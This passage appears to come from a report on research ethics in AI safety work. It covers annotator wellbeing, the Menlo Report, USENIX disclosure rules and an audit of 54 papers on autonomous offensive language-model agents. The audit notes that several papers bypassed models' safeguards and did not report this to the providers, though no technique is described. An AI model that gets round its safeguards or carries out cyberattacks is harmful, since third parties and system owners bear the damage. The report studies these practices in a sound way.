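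The second design removes 80% of the exposure, but it leaves the researchers much less certain about severe messages, which matter most. The sample has only about 20 severe texts, so a model that recognises 80% of them might recognise only 58% of severe messages in general.

Researchers could improve the estimate by having people read more of the messages that the model rates as severe. But this would make each session more distressing, and it wouldn't reveal the severe messages that the model had missed. To find those, someone has to read a random sample of the messages it rated as mild. Fortunately, most of these will be mild if the model is reasonably accurate.

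A larger team would make the first design easier on each person. Twelve annotators could share the 6,000 readings, each reading 500 texts over two and a half weeks. If the harm comes mainly from long exposure, that is a clear improvement. But if some people react badly to even a few texts, a larger team is more likely to include one of them. If 5% of applicants would react this way, the chance of recruiting at least one is 14% with three annotators and 46% with twelve. Self-screening and a mild trial session are therefore more important for a large team.

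Tan and colleagues went much further in replacing human labels. Their six practitioners made 180 readings in all. They then built an automated profile of each practitioner and had each profile label the same 10,003 messages, which would have taken people 60,018 readings.

The saving is large, but 30 messages is a small sample for learning someone's clinical judgement. On messages held back for testing, the chosen methods scored 0.687 for the peer-support workers and 0.704 for the clinicians, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The profiles also agreed with one another slightly more than the practitioners had, so they lost some of the disagreement that the study was meant to preserve. Tan and colleagues describe the profiles' labels as proxies, not human judgements, and say that practitioners must still score the chatbots' responses before anyone makes claims about clinical safety.

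That would mean more reading, but the researchers can decide in advance how much. If they only need to know whether a model misses more than half of the severe messages, a small sample may be enough. If they want to show that it misses fewer than 5%, they will need at least 59 severe messages even if the model recognises all of them, and considerably more if it misses any. They should do this calculation before recruiting anyone, and stop the labelling once they have the precision they need.

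## Who checks these decisions and what papers report

Researchers usually decide for themselves what to withhold, when to tell a developer and how much distressing text an annotator should read. An ethics board (in the United States, an institutional review board or IRB) may review the plan before the study begins, and conference reviewers read the paper after the study ends.

### The Menlo Report's four principles

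Many security researchers base their ethical reasoning on a framework from 2012. Dittrich, Kenneally and colleagues (2012), in *The Menlo Report*, adapted the Belmont Report, a 1979 guide to the ethics of medical and behavioural research, for research on computers and networks. They kept its three principles and added respect for law and public interest:

- **Respect for persons:** people should take part voluntarily and know the risks. Researchers should also consider people whom the study affects without being about them.
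- **Beneficence:** researchers should assess harms and benefits systematically, and keep the harms as small as they can.
- **Justice:** researchers should share burdens and benefits fairly, and not choose subjects merely because they are convenient.
- **Respect for law and public interest:** researchers should check the law, be open about their methods and results, and answer for what they do.

The principles can conflict. In a study of chatbots and distressed users, openness is a reason to print the conversations, but beneficence is a reason to leave them out.

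Dittrich and colleagues want researchers to begin by listing everyone the work could affect (its stakeholders), including criminals, who can use a published vulnerability as a blueprint.

### What security conferences require

For its 2026 security symposium, USENIX, a computing association, turned this advice into conditions for publication. Every paper needs an ethics appendix of up to one page, and the chairs can reject a paper without review if the appendix is missing or inadequate. Authors have to identify the stakeholders, describe how the research and its publication could affect each of them, and list the harms they have reduced and those they have not. They must then justify doing the research and, separately, publishing it, and USENIX tells them that not publishing is sometimes the most ethical choice.

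For the bookkeeping assistant, the stakeholders would include the model's developer, the company that sells the assistant, the businesses that rely on its totals, anyone who might use the assistant for fraud, and the research team. Researchers who had listed the businesses as stakeholders would find it hard to explain why they had not warned them.

USENIX also expects researchers to report a vulnerability as soon as they discover it, and to state whom they told and what happened. It may reject a paper whose authors told nobody before submitting it, unless they give convincing reasons for waiting. It doesn't accept precedent as a justification, so researchers can't defend printing working jailbreaks merely by citing earlier papers that did so.

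Authors may need help with the analysis. *A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* (2025), written in response to the new requirement, suggests that security papers often handle ethics poorly because their authors don't realise what harm the work could do.

Another USENIX rule is awkward for researchers who want reviewers, but not the public, to see dangerous material. Authors must normally submit the artefacts that reviewers need, and USENIX accepts the paper only if those artefacts stay public. Authors can withhold an artefact to prevent misuse before defences are in place, if they explain why. But the rules don't seem to provide for showing a withheld artefact to reviewers in confidence, which *Unvalidated Trust* does.

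*Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2026) compared the 2026 rules of six security conferences and found that only USENIX requires a stakeholder analysis and a list of mitigations in every case. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy requires an ethics section in every paper. ACM CCS requires one only when a paper raises ethical issues, and refers authors to USENIX's policy for details. NDSS tells authors to anticipate the negative consequences of both doing the research and publishing it. EuroS&P and AsiaCCS have only a sentence or two on ethics. All six can reject a paper that doesn't deal with ethics adequately, but authors may struggle to tell what counts as adequate from such short rules.

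USENIX's rules suit jailbreaks better than failures that nobody provoked. USENIX welcomes research on jailbreaks but wants papers on a model's robustness to involve an adversary. A study of how chatbots answer people in distress would probably be out of scope, so it would be more likely to go to a machine-learning, language-technology or medical venue, where these rules don't apply.

### What 54 papers reported

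Happe and Cito also examined how researchers had reported on ethics in 54 papers from 2023 to 2026, most of which predate the 2026 rules. The papers cover autonomous offensive agents, in which a language model selects and carries out the steps of a cyberattack. Companies pay for such attacks on their own systems, called penetration tests, to find weaknesses, but a criminal could use the same agent to attack someone who never agreed to a test.

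A database search produced 35 of the papers, all peer-reviewed. The other 19 were preprints that cited one of two early studies in the field. Happe and Cito wrote one of those studies, so they were partly auditing their own work. The table shows the results for all eleven dimensions.

| Dimension | Papers, out of 54 |
|---|---|
| Ethics statement | 20 have a separate section and 17 discuss ethics elsewhere |
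| Stakeholders who benefit | 30 name two or more, and 24 name one |
| Good and bad effects | 24 discuss both, and 4 of these weigh them explicitly and state a decision |
| Dual use | 31 recognise it, and 19 of these give a concrete example |
| More capable future models | 9 discuss them, and 2 of these mention greater potential for abuse |
| Protection of the experiment | 49 describe at least one safeguard, such as isolating the agent |
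| Ethics review | 1 mentions a review, and 9 others might have needed one |
| New software vulnerabilities | 1 reports finding any, and its authors told the vendors |
| Bypassing a model's safeguards | 9 did so and none reports telling the provider; 3 others chose a model with weaker safeguards |
| Release | 21 published code, 6 printed offensive prompts only, 4 withheld or restricted code for security reasons, and 23 don't mention release |
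| Advice for defenders | 4 give advice specific to AI attackers, and 13 give general advice |

The main finding is that 31 of the 54 papers (57%) recognised dual-use risk, but only eight (15%) reported a concrete mitigation. Happe and Cito counted a mitigation as concrete if the researchers had disclosed a vulnerability or a bypass, withheld or restricted their code for security reasons, or given defenders advice specific to AI attackers.

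The size of the gap depends on that definition. With general advice included, 33% of the papers reported a mitigation. In their most generous calculation, Happe and Cito also assumed that researchers who didn't mention releasing code had withheld it to prevent abuse, and that those who protected their own laboratory had recognised the wider danger. Even on those assumptions, 96% of the papers recognised the risk but only 70% mitigated it.

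Laboratory safeguards were much more common, at 91%. They protect bystanders during the experiment, but anyone who later downloads the agent can remove them. Researchers who recognised the danger did not seem more reluctant to share their work. Of the papers that released code or prompts, 70% recognised dual use, compared with 44% of those that released neither.

Happe and Cito suspect that nobody reported a safeguard bypass because researchers see the bypass as a by-product of building the agent. Some researchers may also have had nowhere to report it, since several developers exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. Others may have told the provider without saying so in the paper.

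The same uncertainty applies to the whole audit, because it measures what researchers wrote, not what they did. Happe and Cito describe a missing statement as a gap in reporting, not evidence of misconduct. They studied one specialised field, where most papers automate known attacks, so the percentages may not hold for research on jailbreaks or self-harm. Happe coded the papers himself, used two language models as a check, and reviewed the conflicting codes with Cito.

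Most of the papers predate the 2026 rules, so the audit can't show whether those rules work. Happe and Cito are sceptical because authors can meet most of the requirements by describing possible harms without preventing any. They cite an earlier audit of authors' impact statements for NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, which also suggested that a norm alone doesn't make researchers deal with harm.

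### Why an ethics board may not consider misuse

US ethics boards follow a regulation called the Common Rule. As Dittrich and colleagues explain, it defines a human subject as a living person with whom researchers interact or whose identifiable private information they obtain. Under the rule, boards also should not count the possible long-range effects of applying the new knowledge as risks of the research. A board would therefore ask whether a conversation with a chatbot might upset a volunteer, but might never ask whether a stranger could misuse the published prompts.

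Dittrich and colleagues prefer to decide which studies need ethical scrutiny by asking whether the work could harm people, including people who aren't its subjects. They warn that review boards with little technical expertise might wrongly treat risky computer research as exempt. USENIX does not accept board approval as a substitute for the authors' own analysis, and ACM CCS calls approval "neither strictly necessary nor always sufficient".

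Annotators can also get less attention from a board than their work deserves. For *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) paid 828 people to rate how toxic posts were towards groups such as Muslims, women and LGBTQ+ people. Their board reviewed the study because of possible risks to mental health, and classed it as exempt from full review. The annotators still received content warnings and a guide to mental health resources.

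The ruling may well have been reasonable, since each person spent less than half an hour on the task. But a reader who sees only the word "exempt" can't tell whether the board considered how much each annotator would read, and another team could get the same ruling for a task that takes months.

*Uncovering Intervention Opportunities for Suicide Prevention with Language Model Assistants* (Ranjit, Cho and colleagues, 2025) took months of work and used reports on suicides from coroners, medical examiners and police. The researchers' review board ruled that the project was not human subjects research and needed no approval. The ruling fits the Common Rule's definition, because the reports concern people who have died and contain no identifying details.

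The definition also leaves out the people who read the reports, because the study collected no data about them. Two graduate students and a suicide-prevention expert each labelled 984 narratives, and the last 634 took three months. The team arranged its own safeguards, including regular debriefings and an instruction to stop whenever they felt the slightest wish to. But the students were meant to report any distress to the expert, who also supervised their work. USENIX asks teams to show that their most junior members were free to make the decisions that were right for them. Once the board had ruled the project outside its remit, it did not have to consider whether the students had that freedom.

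Few papers on similar material mention an ethics board. In *Web(er) of Hate*, Wang, Caines and Hutchings (2025) reviewed 135 hate-speech datasets. Only 14 of the papers introducing them said that a board had approved the work or found it exempt. Another 27 discussed ethics without saying whether a board had reviewed the work. Nine discussed the well-being of annotators, participants or researchers, although most of these datasets require somebody to read hateful text. Some papers introduced more than one dataset, so these counts represent at least about 10%, 20% and 7% of the papers.

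Eleven of the papers considered misuse, and their authors typically concluded that the benefits outweighed it. Wang and colleagues note that more recent papers address ethics more often, and that a board may have reviewed a study even if the paper doesn't mention a review.

### What an ethics statement can achieve

By the time reviewers read an ethics statement, the researchers have run the experiment and the annotators have read the texts. The paper may already be public, because USENIX lets authors post a preprint during review. Authors who submitted on the February 5, 2026 deadline were due to get a decision on May 14. If they had posted a preprint the day they submitted, any dangerous prompt in it would have been public for 98 days by then, and a reviewer's objection would have come too late to withhold it.

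Rejection is also a weak penalty, because authors can leave the preprint online and submit the paper elsewhere. There is no clear sign that peer review has improved reporting so far. In Happe and Cito's audit, the preprints discussed ethics about 1.5 times as often as the peer-reviewed papers, but the audit covered so few papers that the difference could be due to chance.

The requirement is more useful if researchers know about it before the study begins. If they know they must give a disclosure date, they have a reason to contact the developer before the submission deadline. Knowing they must describe how they protected their team gives them a reason to plan breaks and keep records. But many may not read the rules until they are writing the paper. It would help if research leaders reviewed projects while the work can still change, as the Partnership on AI advises.

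Reviewers can also improve a paper before it is public, for example by asking the authors to replace a transcript with ratings. If a developer needs more time, authors can delay publication after acceptance. USENIX normally publishes first-round papers after the final versions are due in mid-January, but authors could ask it to hold them until the conference opened on August 12.

### A checklist for authors and reviewers

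Happe and Cito want conferences to ask authors what concrete steps prevent harm and what harm remains. The answers will be more useful to reviewers if they include evidence. Suvarna and colleagues, for instance, acknowledge that bad actors could misuse their dataset and promise to make its intended use clear when they release it. Reviewers can't check that promise before publication, and someone who wants to misuse the data can ignore the stated use.

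| Subject | Claim a reviewer can verify | Statement of intention |
|---|---|---|
| Telling the developer | The date of the report, who received it, and a copy of any reply | "We will notify the affected companies" |
| Repair | Failure rates before and after, with the model versions and number of trials | "The developer is working on a fix" |
| Ethics board | The ruling, and what the application said about annotators and publication | "We followed the highest ethical standards" |
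| Withheld material | Its absence from the paper and public files, and written rules for access | "Trusted researchers may contact us" |
| Misuse | A list of what the authors left out and why, and of the risks that remain | "We believe the benefits outweigh the risks" |
| Annotators | Hours worked, limits on exposure, pay for skipped texts, and survey results | "We took our annotators' well-being seriously" |

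Some of this evidence would reveal who the authors are, and USENIX requires anonymous submissions. Authors could black out the names for reviewers and give the originals to the conference chairs. However, a copy of a developer's reply shows that the report arrived, but not that the developer acted on it.

Authors will still have to state some intentions, because they can't finish everything before they submit. They can make these easier to check by adding a date and naming the person responsible. If they write "We will tell the remaining three developers by March 1 and record their replies on the project's website", anyone can check on March 2 whether they did.
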